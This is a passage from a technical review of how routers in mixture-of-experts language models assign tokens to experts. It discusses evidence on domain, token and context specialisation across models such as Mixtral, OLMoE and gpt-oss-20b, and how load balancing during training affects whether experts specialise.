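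Raw shares become harder to compare as layers contain more experts. For example, the *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 142 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Rednote releases its first open-source LLM with a Mixture-of-Experts architecture*, the model has 128 experts, of which the router picks six for each token, and two more that are always on. Chance for a routed expert is then 4.7%, and its routing preference could reach 21 if its load is average. A share of 25% would be a preference of more than 5 here, whereas in Mixtral it means no preference. The two permanent experts process every token, so their preference is exactly 1 for every source.

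### Choosing experts for a whole sequence

In all the models so far, the router chooses experts separately for each token. It could also route by sequence, choosing once for a longer stretch of text, so that every token in it goes to the same experts within a layer. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, trained small models both ways to see whether experts would acquire different areas of knowledge. They used mixture-of-experts versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, with four experts in every layer and usually two active. They trained some on Wikipedia in English, German, French and Italian, and others on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages.

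Fan and colleagues tested the trained models for specialisation using exam questions in six subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans many fields. When the router chose experts for each sequence, it used them in somewhat different proportions for different subjects, though the proportions were similar for some, such as global facts and management. Fan and colleagues call this weak specialisation. When the router chose experts for each token, it used them almost equally for every subject.

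Languages gave the opposite result. Routing by sequence produced the same pattern for all four languages, while routing by token distributed them unevenly across the experts. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because of how the languages break into tokens. That explanation fits both halves of the result, since exam questions in English share most of their common words whatever the subject, while the same question in German and in French shares few.

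The comparison is useful because the exam questions all have the same format, so a difference between subjects can't come from indentation or markup. It also shows that a small model's hidden states contain enough information about subject for a router to use, at least over a whole sequence, although a router that picks experts for each token separately made little use of that information. The result is about preference, and the test was not very sensitive, since preference can't exceed 2 when two of four experts are active.

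Fan and colleagues' measurements of prediction error bear on the other half of the domain hypothesis, that mixture-of-experts models work well because their experts specialise. On OpenWebText, perplexity was 22.6 with routing by token, which produced no topic specialisation, and 25.0 with routing by sequence, which produced some. A dense model with the same number of active parameters reached 24.4. So even without topic specialisation, a mixture of experts can predict considerably better than a comparable dense model. The model with some topic specialisation predicted slightly worse than the dense one, but this doesn't prove that specialisation does harm, because routing by sequence changes other things as well.

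They also assigned each language its own experts by hand, throughout the model. Perplexity was 11.7, against 11.6 for a learned router that also made one choice for all layers, and 10.7 for a router that chose separately in each layer. Dividing experts by language brought no advantage, and Falke and colleagues later found much the same when they reserved experts for languages.

The sorting by subject may not come from what the router learns. Fan and colleagues froze some routers at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the model. With routing by sequence, the frozen router produced a similar weak sorting by subject, and perplexity was no worse than with a trained router. Presumably the rest of the model adjusted the hidden states to suit the router. When they drew new random router weights at every training step, the model had nothing stable to adjust to, the sorting disappeared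 and perplexity rose. These are single runs of small models, and the gap between frozen and trained routers is too small to interpret.

### Mixtral's test repeated on gpt-oss-20b

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test in 2026 on a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific, legal, code and web text, through the model and recorded the router's choices in layers 4, 12 and 20 of 24. They then computed the routing preference for every pair of expert and source. The routing preference is the same whether the Mixtral test measured each source's share of an expert's tokens, as Lasy and colleagues say, or the share of each source's tokens that goes to each expert, as Jiang and colleagues say in their caption.

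In all three layers, the preferences clustered tightly around 1, with most pairs at or slightly below it. Lasy and colleagues plotted a few randomly chosen experts individually, and some of these had sharp peaks for GitHub or arXiv.

With 32 experts and 16 sources, each layer has 512 expert-source pairs. If the sources were equally large and all the tokens from each went to the same four experts, 64 pairs would have a preference of 8 and the other 448 a preference of 0. Even then, every expert would have to handle tokens from two sources, because one source would supply only half of an expert's average load. The measured distribution is very different, which rules out both exclusivity and strong preference as the general rule.

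Only the spread of the preferences is informative, because their average for any source, weighted by how busy the experts are, is always 1. This holds whatever the router does, since every token has to go somewhere. With 32 equally busy experts, if two each had a preference of 6 for GitHub, the other 30 would have to average 0.67. A small number of real specialists would therefore produce a few high preferences, with the rest at or a little under 1. If every source had one such expert, they would make up 16 of the 512 expert-source pairs, about 3%, and would hardly show in a plot of the whole distribution.

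The result is strong evidence against the claim Lasy and colleagues set out to test, that each expert has its own field, but much weaker evidence against the claim that some experts do. As with OLMoE's arXiv expert, though, an expert used much more for one field can still process text from others.

Lasy and colleagues say the flat counts by source are consistent with their hypothesis that an expert handles many unrelated micro-domains. If these were scattered over all the sources, the expert would receive tokens from each source at roughly the average rate. But so would an expert that handles one kind of punctuation, or one that takes tokens more or less arbitrarily. The flat counts are therefore evidence against experts for broad fields, but they don't show which of these alternatives is correct.

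### Whether the results conflict

The same team measured Mixtral and OLMoE in the same way and found flat shares in Mixtral and large deviations in OLMoE, so the difference between them is real. Its cause is less certain. Upcycling is one possible cause, but OLMoE also has eight times as many experts per layer, each much smaller, and the two models were trained on different data. Comparing these two models can't separate the effects of these differences.

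The findings on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b may not conflict. Muennighoff and colleagues highlight the experts that deviate most, whereas Lasy and colleagues base their conclusion on the whole distribution. Both groups report peaks for arXiv and GitHub. The most extreme expert in OLMoE is in layer 0, and the earliest layer that Lasy and colleagues tested in gpt-oss-20b was layer 4. Computing the routing preference for all 1,024 expert-source pairs in an OLMoE layer, using the same 16 sources, would show whether OLMoE's distribution is wider than gpt-oss-20b's or only seems so because Muennighoff and colleagues emphasise the outliers.

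The sources that stand out are arXiv papers in LaTeX, code on GitHub and, faintly, the artificial problems of DM Mathematics, all of which are full of symbols and set phrases that are rare in ordinary prose. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Lasy and colleagues single out a comparable peak for medical or legal writing, where the popular picture of a medical expert or a law expert would predict one. Mixtral routed PubMed abstracts and philosophy papers in practically the same way. When Fan and colleagues kept the format fixed and varied only the subject, a router that chose by token spread the questions almost evenly among the experts, though their model was far smaller than any of the others.

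## What the router responds to: words, context and hidden states

LaTeX papers and computer code may stand out in routing counts because of their unusual tokens. That would fit an older account in which experts specialise in types of words and grammar instead of subjects. One expert might handle numbers and another the forms of "to be", whatever the text is about.

Researchers built up this account between 2017 and 2024, mostly by listing the tokens that particular experts receive. Later experiments kept the word fixed and changed its surroundings, which showed that the router also responds to context, though only a little in the first layer. Both findings make sense because the router reads the hidden state, which starts out close to the bare token and takes in context as it passes through the model.

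### Experts for numbers, verbs and punctuation

Shazeer and colleagues gave early examples from a model that translates English into French, which had a layer of 2,048 experts in the part that reads the English sentence. For a few of these experts, they ranked the words in a batch of text by the weight the router gave the expert. "Researchers", "innovation" and "scientist" were at the top of one list, and "rapidly", "swiftly" and "quick" were at the top of another. The list for expert 752 consisted of the word "a", in phrases such as "plays a critical", "taken a leading" and "have a central". The router can't have chosen this expert by the word alone, because every other "a" would then have ranked just as high.

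*BASE Layers* (Lewis et al., 2021) tests a design with a single layer of 128 experts, in which the router picks one expert for each token. The paper lists the tokens that some of these experts received most often.

| Expert | Most frequent tokens |
|---|---|
| 5 | year, years, billion, million, tonnes |
| 42 | two, 50, 1, 80, 000 |
| 72 | is, was, be, been, were |
| 125 | his, 's, its, their, our |
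| 126 | said, says, means, noting, out |
| 36 | business, bank, financial, science, school |
| 105 | app, Windows, Microsoft, board, 10 |

Most of these are grammatical classes or close relatives of one word, although the last two lean towards a topic. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the model assigns experts mainly by "fairly superficial signals". But they show only 21 of the 128 experts, and they say that for many others the choice depends on longer context, which is harder to display. Such a table therefore favours experts that a list of tokens describes well.

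The same problem affects the examples in *ST-MoE* (2022), by Zoph, Bello and colleagues. Their model has an encoder, which reads a text with gaps in it, and a decoder, which writes the missing pieces. Each half has six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts per layer. They inspected the encoder's routing by hand and found experts for punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, numbers, and visual descriptions such as "dark", "upper" and "blue". They acknowledge that they picked these out from many examples with no clear speciality.

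Zoph and colleagues have a firmer result for the special markers that stand for gaps in the training text. Every encoder layer had at least one expert that specialised in these markers. They measured how evenly the router spread the markers over the experts using entropy, which is about 3.5 when all 32 experts get equal shares. In the encoder, the entropy was 2.2 in the first layer and 1.2 in the last, equivalent to an even spread over about nine experts and about three. In the decoder it was 3.4 in every layer, equivalent to about 30 experts, and they saw no other meaningful specialisation there. They suspect that the training task is responsible, since it gives the decoder fewer tokens to divide at a time and a high proportion of markers. Mixtral and OLMoE are decoder-only models, but they are trained on ordinary text without gaps, so the decoder result may not apply to them.

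A multilingual version of the ST-MoE model had experts that handled numbers, names and function words across languages. One expert processed the English "for", the French "pour", and Chinese and Japanese words with a similar function. This is evidence that the router sorts by grammar or meaning, because "for" and "pour" are different tokens. Zoph and colleagues found no expert for a single language. They attribute this to balancing the load within groups of two to four sequences, which contain so few languages that every expert has to process all of them.

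Jiang and colleagues found no obvious pattern by topic in Mixtral's routing. They then coloured each token in samples of Python code, mathematics and English according to its expert. The pieces of words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went to the same expert. Indentation in code always did, particularly in the first and last layers. They call this "structured syntactic behavior". Muennighoff and colleagues similarly listed the words that OLMoE's experts handle, with one expert for units of measurement and another for family words, though those experts group words by meaning more than by grammar.

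Antoine, Bechet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested more systematically whether experts specialise by grammatical category. In six popular models, they found experts that received particular parts of speech disproportionately often. They could also predict a token's part of speech with high accuracy from its path, the series of experts it passes through from layer to layer. This doesn't show that routers respond to grammar, because many words belong to only one part of speech, and a router that responded to individual words would therefore sort text by part of speech as a side effect.

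### OpenMoE's claim that context doesn't matter

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *OpenMoE* that routing depends on a token's ID, its number in the model's vocabulary, regardless of what the text means. Their model has 32 experts per layer, two of them active for each token.

Xue and colleagues reached this view by dividing text more and more finely. Text from different sources spread almost uniformly over the experts, although expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books. Four programming languages didn't separate either, but human languages did. In talks translated into 12 languages, experts 5 and 16 received an especially large share of both simplified and traditional Chinese, and expert 14 received a large share of Japanese and Korean. Different languages mostly use different tokens, so the researchers then looked at single tokens. The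 token "ed" ends many different words, and "an" can be a word of its own or the start of "another", yet each went overwhelmingly to a few fixed experts. They named this context-independent specialisation.

Xue and colleagues also listed each expert's top ten tokens. Expert 30's included "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31's included "can", "will" and "would". Expert 21, which slightly favoured code, strongly preferred "=", "and" and line breaks. These tokens are common in both code and mathematics, and they think this is the real reason both kinds of text tend to be routed to that expert. This example supports the earlier point that a preference for certain tokens can look like a preference for a domain.

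The token preferences formed early in training. Xue and colleagues compared versions of the model saved at different stages and found that "ed" and "an" went to almost the same experts throughout, even though the developers had meanwhile cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. They suggest that training keeps sending a token to the expert that has learned to handle it because switching to an expert that hasn't been trained on it would raise the prediction error.

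If the router does little more than look up the token, it hardly needs to learn anything. Zoph and colleagues cite Roller and others (2021), who replaced the learned router with a fixed random assignment and got competitive results. Such results weaken the idea that models perform well because their routers find meaningful divisions, though layers at that time usually had fewer and larger experts than Qwen3-30B-A3B has.

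Xue and colleagues also found clear context-independent specialisation in DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral. They attribute the difference to sparse upcycling, which would have given Mixtral very similar experts and started it from a model that had already learned to represent meaning. On this view, context-independent specialisation is a problem of models trained from scratch.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, criticise Xue and colleagues for averaging each token's routing over a whole dataset, plotting only the third mixture-of-experts layer (Xue and colleagues said the layers didn't differ much), and never comparing different tokens in the same context. The averaging matters less if the average is extreme. If "ed" had always gone to the same two experts, context could have had no influence. But if a token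 goes to different experts at different times, the average doesn't show why, and context could well be the reason.

### The same word in different surroundings

Testing whether context affects routing requires keeping the word constant. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, using about 1,000 sentence pairs from the WiC dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, used in either the same sense or different senses. "Carry", for example, has different senses when people carry camping gear and when sound carries over water. The researchers asked the model to define the word in its context and supplied the start of the answer, up to where the word occurs again. They then compared the experts the router picked for the two sentences.

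Their measure corrects for chance. If the router picks $k$ of $N$ experts at random for each of two tokens, it will pick $k^2/N$ experts for both on average. If $o$ is the number of experts that the tokens really share, the score is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

This score is 0 when two tokens share as many experts as expected by chance, and 1 when they share all of them. DeepSeek-R1 uses eight of 256 routed experts for each token, so two tokens would share an average of 0.25 experts by chance, and two tokens with five experts in common would score (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.61. Mixtral 8x7B uses two of eight, so the average by chance is 0.5, and two tokens with one expert in common would score 0.33.

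Olson and colleagues tested six models, two each from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. In all six, the experts chosen for a word in two sentences overlapped more when the word had the same sense in both (p < 0.001). The difference was only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. It was largest in the middle layers and generally larger in bigger models. Even when the meaning changed, the router sent the word to many of the same experts.

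Another test changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence constant. In "My last show was glorious!", Olson and colleagues replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which means much the same, or with "notable", which doesn't. The selected experts overlapped more with those for the original when the replacement was the equivalent word, again in all six models.

Each test partly makes up for a weakness in the other. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense are probably also more alike in subject and phrasing, so the router may be responding to those similarities rather than to the sense. The substitution test avoids this problem by keeping the rest of the sentence the same. But "glorious" and "splendid" may have similar vectors before the model processes any context, so that test shows that routing is sensitive to meaning, but not necessarily to context. Together, the experiments contradict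 the claim that routing depends only on the token ID, but they don't show that context has more influence than the token.

Xi Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test on gpt-oss-20b, putting the word "apple" into an everyday context and a coding context. The router chose largely the same experts for both in the first layer, but its choices diverged in later layers. The same happened with a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one. They believe OpenMoE's different result comes from insufficient training.

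Hayashi and colleagues offer another explanation, that OpenMoE's developers didn't separate the layers. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write the same C function for sorting numbers repeatedly, and collected 851 finished versions. The model picks eight of 256 routed experts in each of its 40 layers. They then lined up the programs and compared the experts used at matching positions, both where the tokens were the same and where they differed. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of experts used at both positions divided by the number used at one or both. The table gives their results for pairs of programs that compile to different instructions, with the approximate number of shared experts.

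| Layer | Same token: similarity | Shared experts, out of 8 | Different tokens: similarity | Shared experts, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 6.6 | 0.101 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 5.2 | 0.223 | 2.9 |
| 26 | 0.433 | 4.8 | 0.188 | 2.5 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 4.6 | 0.118 | 1.7 |
| Chance | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.25 |

In the first layer, routing depends mostly on the token. By layer 14, occurrences of the same token share fewer experts than they do in the first layer, and different tokens in similar contexts share about three. Hayashi and colleagues describe this as context dominating in the middle layers, which is too strong, because in every layer two occurrences of the same token still share more experts than two different tokens do. All the programs answer the same request, so their contexts differ far less than a medical article differs from a contract, and a test with more varied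 text might find a larger effect of context.

Two other measurements from the same experiment show the influence of context more directly. The average similarity for the same token is 0.649 when two programs compile to identical instructions, so that the token's surroundings are nearly the same, and 0.483 when the programs differ. Hayashi and colleagues also followed 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to some point and then split. The similarity for the same token was 0.578 immediately after the split and fell to 0.294 after 200 tokens, which is still 18 times the chance level. The study covers one model and one coding task.

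Neither group tested its explanation on OpenMoE itself. The two explanations could both be right, and so could Xue and colleagues' suggestion that upcycled models differ from those trained from scratch. But the newer experiments do show that context-independent routing isn't a general property of mixture-of-experts models.

The choice of experts still depends strongly on the token. According to Hayashi and colleagues, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) correctly reconstructed 91.2% of input tokens from the choices of experts alone. Context could still influence routing, because a token's path includes many choices, and some can reveal the word while others vary with its surroundings.

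### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Xi Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for both kinds of result. The router computes its scores by multiplying each token's hidden state by a matrix, so a small difference between two tokens' hidden states produces a proportionally small difference in their scores. This is true whether the hidden states are alike because of the word, the grammar or the topic.

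With $W$ for the router matrix and $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the hidden states of two tokens, the simplest version of this is

$$\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| \le \|W\|\,\|x_i - x_j\|$$

The bars around a vector mean its length, and $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. This limit can be far too high, because the router might stretch vectors most in a direction in which real hidden states hardly differ.

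Their Proposition 1 takes the actual hidden states into account. One collects the hidden states of many tokens and finds the $r$ perpendicular directions that account for most of their combined size (the method is called singular value decomposition). Let $\Pi_r$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along those main directions, and $I - \Pi_r$ the operation that keeps only the rest. Then

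$$\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| \le \|W\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(x_i - x_j)\| + \|W(I - \Pi_r)(x_i - x_j)\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. On the right, $\|W\Pi_r\|$ is the most the router can stretch a difference along the main directions. It measures how well the router is aligned with the data, and would be zero if the router ignored those directions. The factor $\|\Pi_r(x_i - x_j)\|$ is the distance between the hidden states along the main directions. The last term is the difference in scores that comes from the remaining directions.

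The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into its part along the main directions and the rest. Since $W$ is linear, the difference in scores is the sum of $W$ applied to each part, so its length is at most the sum of the lengths of those two results. The first of these lengths is at most the length of the part along the main directions times the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector.

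If the last term is negligible, two hidden states that are close along the main directions must get similar scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with $r$ = 1,200, Xi Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states of two tokens differed much less outside the main directions than inside them. They also found that the actual differences in scores were far below the limit, and that in trained models the refined limit was not much tighter than the simple one. The proposition is therefore more useful for its logic than for predicting scores.

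They checked the relationship in the middle layer of five models, on 16 stretches of web text. Each pair of tokens gives one point, with the distance between the hidden states on the horizontal axis and the distance between the scores on the vertical. The points form a triangle that starts as a narrow tip on the left and widens towards the right. On the left, where hidden states are close, the scores are close as well. The area above the tip is empty, as the proposition requires. On the right, where hidden states are far apart, the scores may be far apart or close together. (Some outliers come from the first token of each text, whose hidden state contains extremely large values.)

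Much the same pattern holds for whole texts. Xi Wang and colleagues took 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones and averaged the hidden states over each text. Texts with more similar averages used the experts in more similar proportions. A web text and a mathematical one usually had less similar hidden states than two texts of the same kind. Text from different sources therefore produces different hidden states, which accounts for the preferences by source in models such as OLMoE without requiring any expert to contain knowledge of a field.

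The router's dependence on the hidden state also explains why the word's influence fades after the first layer, since later layers mix more context into that state. On this account, the older word lists and the newer context experiments reflect the same mechanism acting on different hidden states.

The account does not rule out the domain hypothesis. A linear router could send all medical tokens to the same experts if the tokens' hidden states formed a tight, separate cluster and the router used the directions that distinguish it.

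### Similarity is sufficient, roughly, but not necessary

Xi Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the similarity of hidden states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in the use of experts. Their results show that it is not necessary. The wide end of the triangle contains pairs of tokens with very different hidden states but similar scores, and some models show the same pattern for whole texts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in their introduction and results.

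In gpt-oss-20b, the router turns a hidden state of 2,880 numbers into 32 scores. The hidden state can therefore move in at least 2,848 independent directions without changing any of the scores. Two tokens whose hidden states differ greatly along those directions can still go to the same experts.

"Sufficient" also needs qualifying, because Proposition 1 concerns scores, but the router keeps only the top few, and near the cut-off a tiny difference in scores can change which experts run. In the invented four-expert layer described earlier, the hidden state $(0.05, 2)$ gets the scores −1.85, −1.95, 2 and −1.9, so the router picks experts 3 and 1. For $(-0.05, 2)$ the scores are −2.15, −2.05, 2 and −2.1, so the router picks experts 3 and 2, even though no score has changed by more than 0.3.

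In real models too, directions that hardly affect the distance between hidden states can affect the router's lower-ranked choices. Xi Wang and colleagues took the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text and kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of the tokens. Some of these changes may only be swaps in rank among experts that run anyway. A wrong choice near the cut-off probably does limited damage, because the experts there also get the smallest weights.

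Tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same router scores and mostly the same experts, so two tokens that go to completely different experts must have different hidden states. But going to the same experts doesn't show that two tokens have similar hidden states. For example, a researcher who finds drug names and closing brackets in the same expert can't conclude that the model represents them similarly.

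Xi Wang and colleagues also describe specialisation as an "emergent property of the representation space" rather than of the routing architecture, which understates the router's role. The router's matrix determines which differences between hidden states affect the choice of expert, and training adjusts it together with the rest of the model. For example, their own analysis of load balancing predicts that the router becomes insensitive to whatever all hidden states have in common. Their emphasis on the representation space has some support, though, because in experiments by Fan and colleagues even a router frozen at random values could sort text weakly by subject.

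### Expert choices that resist interpretation

Xi Wang and colleagues describe three cases in which what a text is about does not predict its routing, even if routing follows hidden states.

The first experiment used 30 questions from a mathematics competition held in February 2025 (HMMT) and solutions written by 60 different models. It recorded how three mixture-of-experts models routed the text of these solutions, identified the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing in each solution, and compared the sets. The sets overlapped by about 60% when different models had answered the same question, and by about as much when one model had answered different questions. The overlap was clearly higher only when both the question and the model that wrote the solution were the same. This pattern held in all layers.

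An overlap of 60% means, for example, that two sets of 20 experts have 15 in common, since together they contain 25 different experts. This figure is hard to interpret by itself. If a layer used its 32 experts almost evenly, about 26 of them would account for 80% of the use, and two random sets of 26 would already overlap by about 68%. The comparison between the conditions is more informative. It suggests that the way a model writes affects routing about as much as the problem it is solving, which would fit an influence of vocabulary and style. But it isn't evidence against an expert for mathematics, because every text in the comparison was mathematical.

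Xi Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of requests that matched in one respect and differed in another. They asked for two different concepts in the same style, for one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and for solutions to competition problems in different languages. While the model read the requests, its routers chose nearly the same experts for both members of a pair. Once it began to write, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the requests did not predict which.

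The near-identical routing of the requests is less surprising than it sounds, because requests designed to match also share much of their wording. With only three kinds of pair, the experiment can't show how often the requests fail to predict what follows. But it does reveal a limit of the usual method, because the counts for Mixtral, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b on the Pile all come from text that the model reads. A model might use its experts differently when it answers a medical question than when it reads a medical article.

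In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same set of experts to read a passage on the history of Wimbledon and a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult test questions. To test how general this was, Xi Wang and colleagues had the model read one paragraph of their own and noted the 12 experts, out of 32, that each of the last layers used most. When they switched off the other 20 in up to two layers, the prediction error on text that the model only read rose by less than 10% for all four topics they tried. The error rose substantially when they included the model's answers, so the experts that seemed superfluous during reading were important for writing. As the model wrote its answer to the exam question, its choice of experts also diverged from its choice for the Wimbledon passage.

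Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that this has to do with how gpt-oss-20b begins its answers. It opens every answer with the same formal markers and a sentence such as "We need to interpret the problem". The hidden states in the last layers prepare the output, so they might become alike for all requests. The hypothesis explains the end of a request, where the next word starts the answer, more easily than the hundreds of tokens before it. Some evidence supports it, though. The effect weakened when they removed the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, and they found nothing comparable in ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-following model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. In other models they could produce a similar convergence only by repeating the input up to 12 times, which strengthened the component that all the hidden states share.

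If the hypothesis is right, the last layers of such a model sort tokens by the answer it is about to give, so two texts on unrelated subjects can use the same experts there if the model will reply to both in the same way. Routing counts from those layers would then show little preference by source, even if experts in the middle of the model had one. Lasy and colleagues examined no layer beyond layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b's 24, so their flat result can't be due to the last two layers, where switching off most of the experts made little difference.

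## How training makes experts more or less specific to a domain

A router's design allows it to send all medical text to the same few experts, but models differ in how much they separate domains. Mixtral's router distributes biology and philosophy text among its experts in almost the same way, while one OLMoE expert receives nearly every arXiv token. Training conditions may explain much of this contrast. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew in advance a good way to divide the text.

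### Data with a known division

Experts divide the work cleanly on artificial data. According to Falke and colleagues, *Towards Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts Layer in Deep Learning* (Chen and others, 2022) showed that experts naturally specialise when synthetic data form well-defined clusters. Dikkala and others (2023) also drew inputs from artificial clusters, and used the known clusters to compare routers. However, their inputs weren't sequences of tokens, and real domains overlap far more than such clusters do.

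Falke and colleagues brought the idea closer to real text with an eight-language model. The model predicted best when they reserved four experts for each language but fixed the routing only for the half of the tokens whose language was most obvious. For those tokens, they set the scores of all experts outside that language's four to minus infinity. This partly fixed router, which they used as a reference, beat every learned router they tried.

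Experts in a model of natural text can therefore specialise by domain, and this can improve the model's predictions. Ordinary training did not produce this division. Falke and colleagues call the reference router an upper bound on performance, but they showed only that it beat the routers they tested.

Fixing the routing of the other half of the tokens as well made predictions worse. Difficulty identifying their language doesn't explain this, because the researchers' language classifier became almost perfect, even on digits and punctuation, when it could see the surrounding tokens. A router that reads hidden states after attention could presumably also recognise a comma in a Thai article as Thai, but sending it to the Thai experts doesn't seem to help, perhaps because commas do much the same job in every language.

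The experiment doesn't show how each language's text is divided among its four experts. One expert might handle both German drug names and German closing brackets, for example, and still count as a pure German expert.

Xi Wang and colleagues doubt that routing will follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. They cite *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-Based Language Models* (2026), by Li and others, as an example of training with such an objective.

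### The price of perfect specialisation

Load balancing is the main force working against domain experts, and its effect depends on how much text the developers balance over. The penalty introduced earlier, $L = N \sum f_i P_i$, shows why. Suppose a router gives each of the eight languages its own four experts out of 32 and uses those four equally. Over a batch with equal amounts of all eight languages, every expert gets 1/32 of the assignments and of the weight, so the penalty is 1, its value for perfect balance. Over a single German text, four experts get a quarter each and the other 28 get nothing:

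$$L = 32 \times 4 \times \left(\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14\right) = 8$$

The same router is perfectly balanced by one count but badly unbalanced by the other. If each of the $n$ sequences in a batch is in a randomly chosen language, the average penalty for perfect specialisation is $1 + 7/n$.

| Sequences in the count | Average penalty for perfect language experts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.9 |
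| 16 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.1 |

A router that spreads every language evenly over all the experts would have a penalty of 1 in every row. Balancing over single sequences therefore strongly discourages experts from specialising by language, while balancing over 64 sequences hardly does.

Falke and colleagues used the same five batch sizes in their main experiment. They trained small models in 98 configurations, each on about 10.5 billion tokens, and varied the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences it covered. Every sequence contained 8,192 tokens in a single language.

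They measured two properties of each model. One was routing purity, the average share of an expert's tokens from its main language, which can't fall below 1/8 here and covers only tokens whose language is obvious. An expert with a purity of 100% may therefore still process digits and punctuation from all eight. The other measure, expert utilisation, falls when some experts get too few tokens:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(f_i, \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

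If half of the experts share all the tokens equally, each of them contributes only 1/32 to the sum, and utilisation is 0.5.

When the balancing penalty applied to one sequence at a time, weakening it raised purity but lowered utilisation, in a nearly linear trade-off. Balancing over more sequences allowed both to be higher.

Falke and colleagues compared the penalty with corrections to each expert's score and with two procedures that assign tokens to experts in equal or nearly equal numbers. All four methods worked well when they covered enough text, and the choice of method mattered much less than the amount of text. The amount of text, rather than the method, may also explain why experts in the DeepSeek-V3 comparison specialised more when score corrections replaced the penalty, since the corrections use counts from the whole batch.

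Some designs rule out domain experts. In expert-choice routing, as Muennighoff and colleagues describe it, every expert processes the same number of tokens from each sequence, so no expert can be used more for medical documents than for legal ones. An expert can still specialise in particular kinds of words within those documents.

Limits on an expert's capacity have a similar effect. Many developers cap the number of tokens an expert may take from a small batch, and tokens over the cap pass through the layer without any expert processing them. In the eight-language model, stricter caps lowered the highest purity that any configuration reached. With strict caps, the best predictions came instead from strong balancing over little text, because this avoided losing tokens.

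Falke and colleagues argue that developers have adopted strict balancing because they conflated two aims, keeping all experts trained and keeping all processors busy. Keeping experts trained requires only that each gets enough tokens over the course of training, whereas keeping processors busy requires an even load at every step. The conflict with specialisation comes from this second, stricter requirement.

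### Whether more specialised models predict better

Under the domain hypothesis, specialisation also explains why mixture-of-experts models work well. In the eight-language experiment, models that combined high purity with high utilisation tended to predict better. The rank correlation between this combination and prediction error was −0.80, where −1 would mean that models ranking higher on the combination always had lower error.

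The link nearly disappeared on ordinary text. Falke and colleagues also trained all 98 configurations on Dolma3, a public mix of training text. The prediction errors there had a correlation of only −0.28 with the purity and utilisation that the same configurations had reached on the eight languages. They conclude that prediction error on ordinary text is too noisy in small models to show which routing is better. The weak correlation might also mean that settings that produce good language experts do little for English web pages, papers and code.

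A larger experiment supports their reading. They trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in every case, but prediction error fell clearly as the number of sequences rose. It fell most on specialised text, including arXiv papers and mathematics, and less on general web pages.

This fits the idea that balancing over more text lets experts specialise in narrow fields. But the researchers couldn't measure purity in these larger models, because that requires text with known domains. They infer greater specialisation from better predictions, but a less constrained router might also improve predictions in other ways.

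### Small batches and shared directions

*Demons in the Detail* (2025), by Qiu and others, had already compared balancing the use of experts over the tokens on one device with balancing it over the global batch, which is all the text that the devices process before the model's weights change. Falke and colleagues call the first method the default in many public training programs. According to Xi Wang and colleagues, models balanced over small batches lost any form of specialisation and used the same experts whatever the topic.

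Xi Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, their Proposition 2. It treats each hidden state in a batch as the sum of a part $\mu$ that all the tokens share and a part $\xi_i$ that distinguishes token $i$:

$$x_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

The proposition assumes that the distinguishing parts are independent draws from one distribution and average out to zero. It also replaces the usual penalty with a simpler one, the squared distance between the average routing weights and perfectly even ones. With $n$ tokens, $N$ experts and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, this is

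$$L_{\text{simple}} = \left\| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{softmax}(Wx_i) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

Finally, it assumes that all scores are close to zero. The softmax is then almost linear, and expert $j$'s weight is about $1/N$ plus $1/N$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. When one averages over the batch, the distinguishing parts cancel and only the shared part remains:

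$$L_{\text{simple}} \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \left\| W\mu - \overline{W\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

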